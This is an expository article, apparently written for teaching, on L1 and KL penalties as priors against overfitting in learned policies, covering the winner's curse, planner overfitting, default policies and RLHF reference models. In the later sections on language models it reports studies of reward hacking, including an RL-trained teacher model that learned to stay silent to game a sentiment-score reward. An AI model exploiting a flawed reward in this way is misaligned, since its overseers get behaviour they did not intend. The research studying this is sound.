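# L1 and relative-entropy penalties as priors against overfitting in learned policies

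## Why a policy fitted to noisy data makes poor choices

A designer adds an L1 or relative-entropy penalty to a learning objective to keep the result near a chosen default. Statisticians have long used such penalties against overfitting, which happens when a flexible model fits the random error in its sample along with the pattern. Here the model is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Hospitals can use a learned policy to choose treatments, shops can use one to choose discounts, and a chatbot is a policy for choosing the next word. These policies are learned from finite records, so actions look good partly because of random error. The default (the usual treatment, say, or the language model before further training) reflects knowledge that the records lack, and a stronger penalty means that more evidence is needed to depart from it.

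### A shop that chooses between search algorithms

*Bayesian regularization of empirical MDPs* (Gupta, Hill and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of an online shop. A customer types a query, the shop responds using one of several search algorithms, and the customer either buys something or types another query. Each query is a state, each algorithm is an action, and a purchase gives a reward of, say, 1. For each query and algorithm, the transition probabilities are the chances that each other query comes next. A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of the states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, together with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current query and the algorithm used, not on earlier queries.

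The discount factor sets how much later purchases count: a purchase one step away is worth γ, two steps away γ². The value of a state s under a policy π is the expected discounted total of rewards from there on,

$$v^{\pi}_s=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{m\ge 0}\gamma^m r_m \,\Big|\, s_0=s\Big],\qquad\text{so that}\qquad v^{\pi}_s=r^{\pi}_s+\gamma\sum_t P^{\pi}_{st}\,v^{\pi}_t .$$

The second form, the Bellman equation, splits the total into the expected reward now and the discounted value of the customer's next state. The value of an action is the same total if we take that action first and follow the policy afterwards.

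If the shop knew the true rewards and transition probabilities, textbook algorithms would find the best policy exactly. But it has only its logs, so it estimates an empirical model from them. The obvious procedure is to compute the best policy for that model and deploy it as though the model were true.

Suppose that in every state there are two algorithms, and that the better one has a true value 0.02 higher, or two extra purchases per hundred searches. Suppose also that the logs give the difference with a standard error of 0.03. (With purchase rates of 12% and 10%, and no later searches to think about, some 220 logged searches per algorithm would give that precision.) The policy errs whenever the estimated difference comes out below zero. If the errors follow a normal distribution, with Φ its cumulative probability, this happens with probability

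$$\Phi(-0.02/0.03)=\Phi(-0.67)\approx 0.25 .$$

The shop uses the worse algorithm for about 25% of queries. Four times as many logs would halve the standard error and cut the error rate to 9%, but most shops have many rare queries that will never produce that many logs.

### Why the chosen action looks better than it is

An action can have the highest estimate because it is good or because chance in the sample inflated the estimate, so choosing by the estimate favors overestimated actions as well as good ones. On the 250 queries where the shop picks the wrong algorithm, that algorithm looks better by 0.018 on average but is actually worse by 0.02. Over all thousand queries, the estimated value of the chosen algorithm is too high by 0.0096 on average, about half the real gap between the two, even though each estimate is unbiased on its own.

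Economists call this the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates the value of an auctioned prize tends to win it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites two well-known cases. In the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totalled 900 million dollars and the second-highest bids 370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth 8.00 dollars, the winning bid averaged 10.01 dollars. The usual name for the effect in decisions generally is the optimiser's curse, from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

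The proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives it in two inequalities. Write $v_i$ for the true value of action i and $\hat v_i$ for its unbiased estimate. Let $i^*$ be the action with the highest estimate and $i'$ the one that is truly best. Then

$$\hat v_{i^*}-v_{i^*}\;\ge\;\hat v_{i^*}-v_{i'}\;\ge\;\hat v_{i'}-v_{i'} .$$

The left step holds because no action has a higher true value than $i'$, and the right step holds because no action has a higher estimate than $i^*$. The last expression has a mean of zero, so the first has a mean of at least zero. This argument doesn't require the errors to be normal or independent.

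How large the bias gets depends on the number of candidates and on how far apart they are. With equal true values and independent normal errors, the expected overestimate is 0.56 standard deviations for two actions, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten. Distance between the true values helps, though less than the 2006 paper stated. A simulation error had made its figures too small, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to that paper, published these for three actions with evenly spaced true values:

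| Gap between neighbouring true values (in standard deviations of an estimate) | Average overestimate of the chosen action | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 98% |

Errors that shift all the actions' estimated values equally don't affect which action the policy chooses. If a busy December inflates both algorithms' purchase rates equally, their ranking stays the same. Only errors in the estimated difference can change the ranking, so the shop example gives a standard error for the difference and not for the separate values.

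The table's last two columns show separate problems. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on randomised experiments, likewise distinguishes the overstated value of the winner from the loss caused by picking the wrong option. In the shop, the overstatement is 0.0096 per search and the loss is 0.005. Many statistical corrections exist for the overstatement, but as Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) point out in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, correcting the estimate of a bad policy's value does not improve the policy. They add that the problem grows much worse when a policy uses rich individual data to choose actions, since every extra distinction is another chance to choose an action because of estimation error.

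The same group has since shown how large the overstatement can be. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated assigning refugees to cities in a setting where no policy could beat random assignment. The standard method, which evaluates a policy with predictions from a fitted model, still gave estimated employment gains of around 60%. Published estimates for real refugee matching, made the same way, range from 22% to 75%. The group found 55 papers on learned policies in *Management Science*, and 53 of them used this kind of evaluation. Refugee matching may still be useful. After private correspondence about the critique, one of the original teams produced estimates that do not depend on a fitted model, to establish the gains properly.

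Splitting the data, with one half used to learn the policy and the other to evaluate it, is a common remedy that works when the estimates are unbiased and the only problem is random noise. Bastani and colleagues show that it can fail when the outcome model is biased, and regularising that model is one source of bias, because it pulls predictions towards zero where data are thin. Two models fitted in the same way to different halves can share that bias, so the evaluation can miss the error. A penalty on the outcome model therefore does not replace a penalty on the policy.

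The winner's curse can also occur without a fitted value model. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, let small Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions, four candidates at a time, and keep a rewrite if it scored better on a fixed set of test items. The final score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out items by 13 to 20 points when the test set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

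### Prior knowledge written as a penalty

A prior is a probability distribution over the possible answers that expresses what one believed before seeing the data. Bayes' rule multiplies it by the likelihood, the probability of the data under each answer, and the most probable answer after that multiplication is the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, estimate. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

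$$\hat w_{\text{MAP}}=\arg\max_w\,\big[\log \Pr(\text{data}\mid w)+\log \Pr(w)\big].$$

The first term rewards fit and the second works as a penalty on answers that looked implausible beforehand.

The L1 norm of a list of numbers is the sum of their absolute values. An L1 penalty, $\lambda\sum_i|w_i-w_{0,i}|$, grows as the values $w_i$ move away from their defaults $w_{0,i}$. It follows from a Laplace prior, $\Pr(w)\propto\exp(-|w-w_0|/b)$, which has a sharp peak at the default and tails that fall off exponentially on both sides. The negative logarithm of this prior is $|w-w_0|/b$ plus a constant, so $\lambda=1/b$, and a narrower prior (smaller $b$) gives a stronger penalty.

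Now let the data give an estimate $\hat w$ of a single weight, with standard error σ, and let the default be zero. The MAP estimate minimises $(\hat w-w)^2/(2\sigma^2)+\lambda|w|$, and the solution is

$$w=\operatorname{sign}(\hat w)\,\max\big(0,\;|\hat w|-\lambda\sigma^2\big).$$

With σ = 0.1 and λ = 5, the cut-off $\lambda\sigma^2$ is 0.05, so an estimate of 0.30 shrinks to 0.25 and an estimate of 0.04 becomes exactly zero. A penalty on squares (L2) would have shrunk both without making either zero. The cut-off falls as data accumulate, because σ² falls. This is consistent with the remark in the *Regularization* section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* that a regulariser has most effect when there are few examples. The book also shows how a prior can be seen as data. When estimating an average, penalising the squared distance from a default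 m with strength λ gives the same answer as adding λ invented examples with value m.

Relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, compares whole distributions. For a learned policy π and a default policy π₀ in one state it is

$$D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)},$$

the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, taken over the actions of the learned policy. It is zero only when the policies agree. If the default uses algorithm A 90% of the time and the learned policy splits evenly, the divergence is 0.51 (in natural logarithms). Averaging over the default's actions instead gives 0.37. The version above is reverse KL and the other is forward KL, and they punish different departures. Reverse KL becomes infinite if the learned policy ever takes an action to which the default gives no probability.

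Gupta and colleagues apply the MAP interpretation to policies by treating the exponential of a policy's estimated value as its likelihood. With a prior proportional to $\exp(-\beta D)$, the MAP policy maximises estimated value minus β times the divergence. This likelihood is assumed, and it does not include the number of logged searches, whereas the standard error entered the Laplace example automatically. Anyone using the policy version therefore has to set β by hand to reflect how reliable the data are.

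When the noise and the prior are both known, the best rule for accepting a change can be calculated. In Hu and Tang's model, the true effects of proposed changes have mean μ and standard deviation s, and an independent measurement error has standard deviation e. The best rule for a single decision accepts a change only if its measured gain exceeds $-\mu e^2/s^2$. If changes do 2 points of harm on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points and an error of 6, the threshold is 4.5 points. This threshold is a handicap, an amount subtracted from the estimate of any option other than the default before the options are compared. In their pre-registered experiments, however, a rule calibrated on this model did no better over whole runs than keeping whatever scored higher. The formula is optimal for one decision on fresh test items, but the runs made many decisions on the same items.

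### Two meanings of "noisy preference"

In the literature on penalised policies, preferences can be noisy in two different ways. In the shop example, the preference is a ranking of actions computed from outcomes. Every purchase in the log really happened, but the ranking is noisy because the sample is small. In language model training, a preference is usually a person's label saying which of two responses is better, and the label itself may be wrong. More data of the same kind fixes a poorly estimated ranking, but it corrects for wrong labels only to the extent that the mistakes are random and cancel out. It does not remove a bias that all the labellers share. A system trained on human labels can have both problems.

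### Planner overfitting and shorter horizons

Researchers in reinforcement learning (the study of policies learned from reward) had encountered the same failure and treated it with cruder methods before anyone framed the matter as a prior over actions. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) investigated why policies computed with a discount factor lower than the real one sometimes did better in the real environment. They generated 1,000 random Markov decision processes (MDPs) with ten states and two actions and fixed the true discount factor at 0.99. For each MDP, they drew data sets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 ten-step trajectories under random actions. They then planned on the model estimated from each data set, using discount factors from 0 to 0.99, and scored each policy in the true MDP. Loss was lowest at an intermediate discount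 factor and rose on either side. Averaged over the MDPs, the best discount factor rose with the amount of data but stayed below 0.65 even with 50 trajectories.

Their explanation is that a low discount factor shrinks the set of policies that planning can return. They assume here that rewards are known and only transitions are estimated, so at γ = 0 only one policy can be optimal, the one that takes the highest immediate reward. As γ approaches 1, nearly every policy is optimal for some set of transition probabilities, so planning from an unlucky sample can return any of them.

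Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, named this failure planner overfitting and found the same U-shape when they varied a policy's randomness or size. On the same kind of random MDP, they planned for policies that take a random action with probability ε. Intermediate values of ε did best, and the best ε fell as data grew, making the results almost a mirror image of the discount curves. For Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, they fitted a neural network model to 40,000 episodes and used it to train policies with a single hidden layer of 1 to 2,000 units. Larger policies kept scoring better in the learned model, but performance in the actual simulator declined beyond about 250 units.

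For the random MDPs in these experiments, the error bound that Jiang's group had proved is lowest at an intermediate discount factor only with roughly 50,000 to 900,000 samples, whereas in the experiments an intermediate factor works best with just a few dozen short trajectories. The bound explains the shape of the curve but doesn't help in choosing a discount factor.

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, made the link to penalties exact for temporal-difference learning, a family of methods that improve value estimates one observed step at a time. Lowering the discount factor from $\gamma_e$ to γ gives the same updates as keeping $\gamma_e$, rescaling the rewards and the learning rate, and adding a penalty of

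$$\frac{\gamma_e-\gamma}{2\gamma}\,\hat V(s)^2$$

on the estimated value of each visited state. Going from 0.99 to 0.8 amounts to a coefficient of 0.12. In 4×4 grid worlds, averaged over 1,000 random instances, a lower discount factor helped most when data were few, and an ordinary L2 penalty did about equally well. In MuJoCo, a set of simulated robot-control tasks, with 20 random seeds per setting, the best discount factor was around 0.99 at 200,000 steps of experience and generally lower with less. There neither method was consistently ahead.

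This penalty is weighted by how often each state appears in the data, so it is weakest where the estimates are worst and absent where there are no data. Amit and colleagues predicted that a lower discount would therefore help less when visits are uneven, and it did. But plain L2, which has no such weighting, also lost its benefit in those cases, so the weighting cannot be the whole explanation.

A lower discount factor can also be read as a prior on the model, much as *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats such methods as regularising the transition matrix. Suppose each estimated transition distribution P becomes the mixture (1 − ε)P + εu, where u is one fixed distribution over next states. The u term in the Bellman equation is then the same for every state and action, so it cannot change which action is best. The remaining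 terms are those of the original model with discount factor γ(1 − ε), which is 0.59 when γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.4. Planning with a discount factor of 0.59 therefore gives the same policy as planning with 0.99 and assuming that, four times in ten, the shop's action has no influence on the customer's next state.

That is a kind of default, but it includes no information about which search algorithm is better. If the shop's two algorithms differ only in their effect on the immediate purchase, the error rate is 25% whatever the discount factor. Handicapping one algorithm can lower the error rate if the shop knows, from something other than these logs, which one to handicap.

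## Choosing the default behaviour that the penalty favours

Handicapping one of the shop's two algorithms requires deciding which one to handicap and by how much. With a KL penalty, the designer makes both decisions by choosing the default policy π₀, which assigns a probability to every action in every state. Those probabilities and the penalty strength β determine how much evidence each action needs.

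### Zero and near-zero probabilities

Take a single state and let q(a) be the estimated value of action a. The learner maximises $\sum_a \pi(a)q(a)-\beta D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, and the best policy is

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{q(a)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. (Substituting for q turns the objective into $\beta\log Z-\beta D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which is largest when π = π*.) The default probability multiplies the whole expression. If it is zero, the action keeps a probability of zero however good it looks, and no amount of data can change that.

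Now suppose that the default favours algorithm A over algorithm B. B becomes the likelier choice only if its estimated advantage exceeds $\beta\log(\pi_0(A)/\pi_0(B))$, which is B's handicap. With β = 0.01 and an estimated advantage of 0.02 for B, the results are:

| Default probability of B | B's handicap | Learned probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 88% |
| 10% | 0.022 | 45% |
| 1% | 0.046 | 7% |
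| 0.1% | 0.069 | 0.7% |
| 0 | infinite | 0 |

Once an action is rare, each further tenfold cut in its default probability adds about 2.3β to its handicap. If a designer sets that probability to 1% when 10% would have been right, more evidence can overcome the mistake, but no amount of evidence can overcome a default of zero.

### Uniform policies and current practice

The simplest default gives every action the same probability. With n actions, the divergence from this default is log n minus the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. Penalising the divergence is therefore the same as rewarding entropy, which is ordinary entropy regularisation. Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019) list the usual reasons for it in *Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL*: it keeps the policy exploring, encourages it to learn several solutions, and makes it more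 robust to errors in the model. They find a uniform default a less obvious choice when there are many possible actions; for a chatbot, for example, it would favour random strings of words.

A designer who chooses a uniform default assumes no knowledge of which action is better. The penalty then makes the choice more random without changing the ranking of the actions. In the shop example, with β = 0.01, the chance of using the worse algorithm on a query rises from 25% to about 28%.

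Current practice is a more informative default, and a sensible one if the people who set it knew things that the logs leave out, as doctors often do about their patients. But practice is often a fixed rule, which gives every alternative a probability of zero. The designer can avoid this by adding one imaginary use of each action to the counts, so that an action used N(a) times out of N gets the probability (N(a) + 1)/(N + n). If the shop has answered a query 20 times, always with A, then B gets 1/22 and a handicap of 3.0β. After 500 such searches, B gets 1/502 and a handicap of 6.2β. The larger handicap is reasonable if someone chose A afresh each time for good reasons. If A was just the factory setting, the handicap has doubled because of repetition, and the designer should set B's probability by hand.

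### Policies copied from demonstrations

The add-one formula comes from *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2024), which uses it to copy an expert. The learner first fits a policy to recorded expert choices (behaviour cloning), then practises in the real environment with a KL penalty for deviating from that policy. The designer assumes that the expert is nearly optimal and that the cloned policy matches the expert closely.

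Their central bound has a short proof. Let D now be the divergence summed over a whole episode, $\pi_E$ the expert's policy and $\hat\pi$ a learned policy whose penalised value is within ε of the best possible. Then

$$V^{\hat\pi}\;\ge\;V^{\hat\pi}-\beta D(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\;\ge\;V^{\pi_E}-\beta D(\pi_E\,\|\,\pi_0)-\varepsilon .$$

The left step holds because a divergence is never negative, and the right step because the learner could have chosen the expert's policy. So the learned policy is worse than the expert by at most $\varepsilon+\beta D(\pi_E\,\|\,\pi_0)$. This argument holds however the designer obtained π₀, so any default works if some near-optimal policy has a small divergence from it.

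With N demonstrations, the expert's divergence from the copy shrinks roughly as 1/N, so the designer can raise β in proportion to N without loosening the bound. A stronger penalty also reduces the number of practice episodes needed, which is of order 1/(βε). Combining these results, Tiapkin and colleagues get a requirement of order 1/(Nε²) episodes, compared with 1/ε² without demonstrations, so doubling the number of demonstrations halves the practice required. The result is useful only for its scaling, because the factor in front of 1/(Nε²) is already 4 billion for ten states, two actions and ten-step episodes.

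### Copies that are too certain

A default policy copied from an expert can be accurate in states the expert visited and badly wrong in others. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) investigated this problem in simulated robots. Each action is a list of numbers, and the default is usually a normal distribution. A neural network computes its mean and variance from the state, but fitting the network to demonstrations does not control the variance in other states. The researchers found that the variance was small near the demonstrations and collapsed towards zero away from them, where the policy should have been least certain.

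The KL penalty magnifies this mistake. If the learned policy and the default have the same variance σ₀² but their means differ by d, the divergence is d²/(2σ₀²). A difference of 0.5 gives a penalty of 12.5β when the variance is 0.01 and 125β when it is 0.001. The penalty for leaving the default is therefore largest in the states where the default is least reliable.

Rudner and colleagues isolated the effect by fixing a default's mean where it achieved 60% of the best performance and varying only its variance, from 0.01 down to 0.001. As the variance fell, the penalty and the training gradients exploded, and returns stalled or collapsed. Even smaller variances caused arithmetic overflow.

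Putting a floor under the variance isn't enough to fix the problem. The neural-network defaults in the experiments already had a floor of about 0.01, and training still went wrong. A floor limits the size of the penalty, but the penalty still pulls the policy towards a poor mean. Training improved with a variance that grows with distance from the demonstrations, which came from a Gaussian process, a model that interpolates between examples. In one test, a simulated hand had to open a door. All the defaults had the same mean, good enough to succeed about 80% of the time, and differed only in their variance. Policies learned with variances from neural networks, including ensembles, never got above 20% success, while those learned with the Gaussian process reached nearly 100%.

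The damage is sometimes smaller. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, ensembles trained on 15 demonstrations did nearly as well as the Gaussian process. In problems with finitely many states and actions, add-one smoothing avoids the collapse because it gives states with no demonstrations a uniform default.

Another answer is to reduce the penalty gradually to zero during training. Gehring, Gopinath and colleagues (2022) did this in *Leveraging Demonstrations with Latent Space Priors*, using a default for a simulated humanoid trained on 20 minutes of motion capture, since the default is most useful before the learner has found much reward. They also used forward KL, which requires the learned policy to keep some probability on everything the default does but still allows actions the default never takes. They add that a permanent penalty may be better where departures from the default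 could be destructive.

### Hiding part of the input from the default

Gehring and colleagues' default predicts the next movement from earlier movements only, without information about the task. Galashov and colleagues had studied this idea, which they call information asymmetry, for a default that learns alongside the policy. If such a default received the same input as the policy, it could copy the policy and the penalty would fall to zero, so they withhold part of the input. The default that minimises the penalty is then the policy's average behaviour over all situations that differ only in the withheld part.

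Suppose the shop hides the query from the default, and the learned policy uses A for 70% of searches and B for 30%, depending on the query. The best default is then 70/30 for every query. The penalty is 0.36β when the policy uses A and 1.20β when it uses B. The average, 0.61β, is β times the mutual information between query and algorithm, which measures how much the choice depends on the query. In general, the expected divergence is at least as large as the mutual information, so the learner incurs a penalty for using the hidden information.

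This suits noisy logs. The estimate for one rare query may be mostly error, but an average over thousands of queries is not, and the penalty pulls the policy's behaviour on the rare query towards that average. The designer has to know which input should seldom matter. For a humanoid walking to a target, Galashov and colleagues could hide the target from the default policy, because walking is much the same whatever the destination. They report much faster learning on certain tasks. If the shop's algorithms differ in which queries they handle well, hiding the query from the default would penalise the policy for learning the distinction it needs.

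### The language model before reinforcement learning

For language models, the usual default is the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a KL penalty towards a reference policy the most popular regulariser in this kind of training as of 2026. Designers who use the earlier model as the reference assume that its ordinary responses are sensible. They also rely on the reward model, which scores responses during training, being most accurate near the earlier model's responses. As Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this is because the reward model learned from comparisons between those responses.

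How much this default helps depends on how good the earlier model is. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, proved a theorem about this for a simple planning task. The model receives a start and a target in a network of nodes and writes out a path, earning a reward of 1 if the path is valid. They assume that the model's choice of next node depends only on the current node and the target. Training then settles where each next node k either has probability zero or satisfies

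$$q(k)\;\propto\;q_{\text{base}}(k)\,e^{\,p(k)/\beta},$$

where $q_{\text{base}}$ is the probability in the model before reinforcement learning and p(k) is the chance that a path through k turns out valid.

If two next nodes both always lead to the target, p is 1 for both, and their probabilities keep the ratio they had in the base model. The penalty therefore preserves diversity when the base model is capable. But p lies between 0 and 1, so training can raise a good node's probability relative to a bad one's by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$. At β = 0.5 that factor is 7.4, so if the base model gives the only valid node a probability of 1%, training can raise it to at most 7%. This limit obstructs learning when the base model is weak.

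Wang and colleagues tested this with a one-layer transformer on a random network of 100 nodes. Without a penalty, training accuracy reached 100%, but the model produced fewer different paths until only one was left for each pair of nodes. Accuracy on new pairs then declined. With stronger penalties, the model kept more paths but had lower training accuracy. All the runs started from the same base model, so they did not test the claim about weak base models, which rests on the formula.

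### The imitation argument of Cohen and colleagues

Before reinforcement learning, a language model is a copy of people, made from human text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to a copy of people does not guarantee staying close to people. Suppose that people never do X, but the copy does X 1% of the time because it has not seen enough data to rule X out. People's divergence from the copy is then about 0.01. A learned policy that also does X 1% of the time has zero divergence from the copy but infinite divergence from people.

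Their main theorem strengthens this concern. It concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the people it copies and gives less prior weight to hypotheses that take longer to describe. Each hypothesis has a variant that makes identical predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts reward-maximising behaviour. If the variant takes Δ more bits to describe, it has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original's weight. Past data cannot lower that share, because both hypotheses predicted the data equally well. So when the event occurs, a learned policy can switch to maximising reward for a penalty of about Δ bits in total, even if the people would never behave that way. More training data help only by making new events more complicated to describe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

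Because no real system is an ideal imitator, the paper also reports an experiment. The language model Mixtral played a student, and a second copy, trained by reinforcement learning, played the teacher. The teacher's reward was how positive the student's replies sounded to a sentiment classifier. The teacher had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats (units of natural logarithm) for the whole conversation instead of a fixed β. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, so that the student said nothing either. With 10 nats, this happened only some of the time. Most of the KL divergence accrued in the first few turns, since silence is easy to predict once it has begun. GPT-3.5, judging pairs of conversations, preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time.

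With a budget of 10 nats, the learned policy can always do something that the default does only once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so they conclude that the trained teacher's behaviour had diverged more from people's than from Mixtral's, but they did not measure that frequency. The theorem also requires the behaviour to be simple because it is optimal. They acknowledge that silence was simple for another reason, so the experiment supports only part of the theory.

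The bound of Tiapkin and colleagues partly addresses this problem. It also needs only a small divergence of the expert from the copy, and it guarantees good results when the reward is correct. In that case, good behaviour only has to incur a small penalty, which a faithful copy ensures. If the reward is flawed, bad behaviour must also incur a large penalty, and copying the expert faithfully does not guarantee that.

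The same difference explains why Rudner and colleagues want a default that allows a wider range of actions in unfamiliar states, while Cohen and colleagues want one that allows a narrower range. A robot hand that earns its reward only by opening the door can safely explore. The teacher's reward was a sentiment score, so freedom to explore let it exploit the score. Cohen and colleagues propose giving each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis gives it. If three hypotheses give an action 30%, 2% and 0%, it gets 0%. When the probabilities add up to less than one, the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability. With high probability, a policy within the KL budget of this default is also within the same budget of the people being imitated. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a default for a language model.

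### Moving the default during training

If reinforcement learning has already improved a model, penalising departures from the original seems wasteful. An alternative is to penalise departures from the best checkpoint (saved copy of the model) so far. *ARMOR* (2026) reports testing this on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, with the reference set to the checkpoint just before validation scores began to fall. The reverse KL penalty still did not keep training stable while the model improved. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest validation score also risks the winner's curse, because the highest score is likely to be partly luck.

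Another alternative is to reset the reference to the current policy at regular intervals. In theory, this is just a roundabout way of weakening the penalty. Each round multiplies the previous policy by $e^{R/\beta}$, where R is the reward, so after k rounds that each reach their optimum, the policy is

$$\pi^{k}(a)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a)\,e^{kR(a)/\beta}.$$

This is also the optimum for the original default with strength β/k. In Bayesian terms, the learner has counted the same evidence k times.

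Ackermann and colleagues tested whether the two are equivalent in practice. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, both to label the training comparisons and to evaluate the results. With resets, the reference became the current policy every 200 gradient steps. These are the percentages of summaries that the gold model preferred to the reference summary:

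| Model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For Pythia 1B, they also kept the original reference and lowered the strength to β/i in round i, which gave each round the same optimum as with resets. This schedule clearly beat a fixed β but did not match the resets. A weaker β from the start did not match them either. A run with resets at β = 0.3 and a single run at β = 0.06 reached similar training rewards at the point where they should match in theory, but the gold score was much higher with resets.

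Their explanation is that the policy's path through training matters as well as where it ends up. A recent reference keeps the policy near the good region that the last round found, whereas a weaker pull towards the original model does not. They also found that late in each round, after the reward had stopped rising, the gradients shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own responses. The next round then started where the proxy reward was more reliable.

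On a second dataset, AlpacaFarm, resets did not help consistently. Win rates for three sizes of Qwen model were 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% with resets, against 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% with a fixed reference. Resets also need many more gradient steps. They are worth trying when a fixed reference has stopped producing gains and a reliable held-out score is available. The held-out score is needed because a reset default includes any errors the policy has already learned from the reward.

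### Questions to ask of a proposed default

- What does the default know that the training data do not? A default fitted to the same logs, or reset to a policy trained on the same reward, may share their errors.
- How well does it perform on its own? It is usually cheap to run the default unchanged and find out.
- What would the best plausible action cost? List a few actions that an expert might defend and compute β log(1/π₀) for each. An infinite answer means that the default needs smoothing.
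- How certain is it in states that its data do not cover? Compare its spread there with its spread on familiar states. If it is narrower, expect the problem that Rudner and colleagues found.
- Can the reward be trusted in those unfamiliar states? If so, a broad default leaves room to learn. If not, it leaves room to exploit the reward, and it may be better to pass such cases to a person.
- What is the worst simple habit that the default shows once in 20,000 episodes? A total divergence of 10 nats is enough to make it permanent.

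## Penalising departures from a preferred action: L1 and KL on the same problems

Gupta and colleagues use the knowledge that, in most states, one particular action is better than the others. In the shop, that action is using the newer search algorithm. They write ξ(s) for the preferred action in state s, make it the default, and penalise departures from it with either an L1 or a KL penalty. Both penalties in effect subtract a handicap from the estimated reward of every other action, and they give nearly the same results on the same data.

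### The L1 penalty as a fixed handicap

Compare a policy with a default that always takes ξ(s). The preferred action loses exactly the probability that the other actions gain, so the L1 distance between the two is twice the probability that the policy gives to the other actions. Gupta and colleagues drop the factor of two and penalise that probability at a rate of λ per visit to the state. The expected reward minus the penalty is then

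$$r^{\pi}_s-\lambda\sum_{a\neq\xi(s)}\pi(a|s)\;=\;\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\big(r^a_s-\lambda\,\mathbf 1[a\neq\xi(s)]\big),$$

where the indicator $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 for every action except the preferred one. The right-hand side is the expected reward in an ordinary MDP where every other action earns λ less. So the penalty needs no new algorithm. The shop subtracts λ from those rewards and solves the usual Bellman equation,

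$$v_s=\max_a\Big[r^a_s-\lambda\,\mathbf 1[a\neq\xi(s)]+\gamma\sum_t P^a_{st}\,v_t\Big].$$

The penalised reward is linear in the probabilities, so unless there is a tie, the best policy puts all its probability on one action. It therefore either always takes the preferred action or never does, unlike the single weight in the earlier example, which shrank part of the way to its default.

If the decision has no later consequences, the policy departs from the preferred action only where the other action's estimated reward is higher by more than λ. Over a whole session, the comparison also includes later purchases and penalties. Without discounting, the objective is the estimated number of purchases minus λ times the expected number of searches sent to a non-preferred algorithm. With λ = 0.02, a plan that departs on three searches must be estimated to add more than 0.06 purchases per session.

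The calculated values $v_s$ include the handicaps, so they are too low to serve as sales forecasts. To forecast sales, the shop should recompute the chosen policy's value with the original rewards, preferably on different logs because of the winner's curse.

### When a handicap reduces errors

In the running example, with a true gap of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.03, the shop picks the worse algorithm for 25% of queries. The shop now makes A the preferred algorithm and gives B a handicap of 0.02.

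Where A is better, the shop errs only if B's estimated advantage exceeds 0.02, which requires an estimation error of 0.04. The probability of that is Φ(−0.04/0.03), or 9%, the same improvement that four times as many logs would bring. Where B is better, its estimated advantage is as likely to fall below 0.02 as above it, so the error rate rises from 25% to 50%. If A is better in a share p of states, the handicap reduces errors overall when

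$$0.091\,p+0.5\,(1-p)<0.252,\qquad\text{that is, when } p>0.61 .$$

The same calculation for other handicaps gives:

| Handicap on B | Errors where A is better | Errors where B is better | Handicap helps if A is better in more than | Total errors if A is better in 80% of states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | – | 25% |
| 0.01 | 16% | 37% | 55% | 20% |
| 0.02 | 9% | 50% | 61% | 17% |
| 0.03 | 5% | 63% | 65% | 16% |
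| 0.05 | 1% | 84% | 71% | 18% |
| infinite | 0% | 100% | 75% | 20% |

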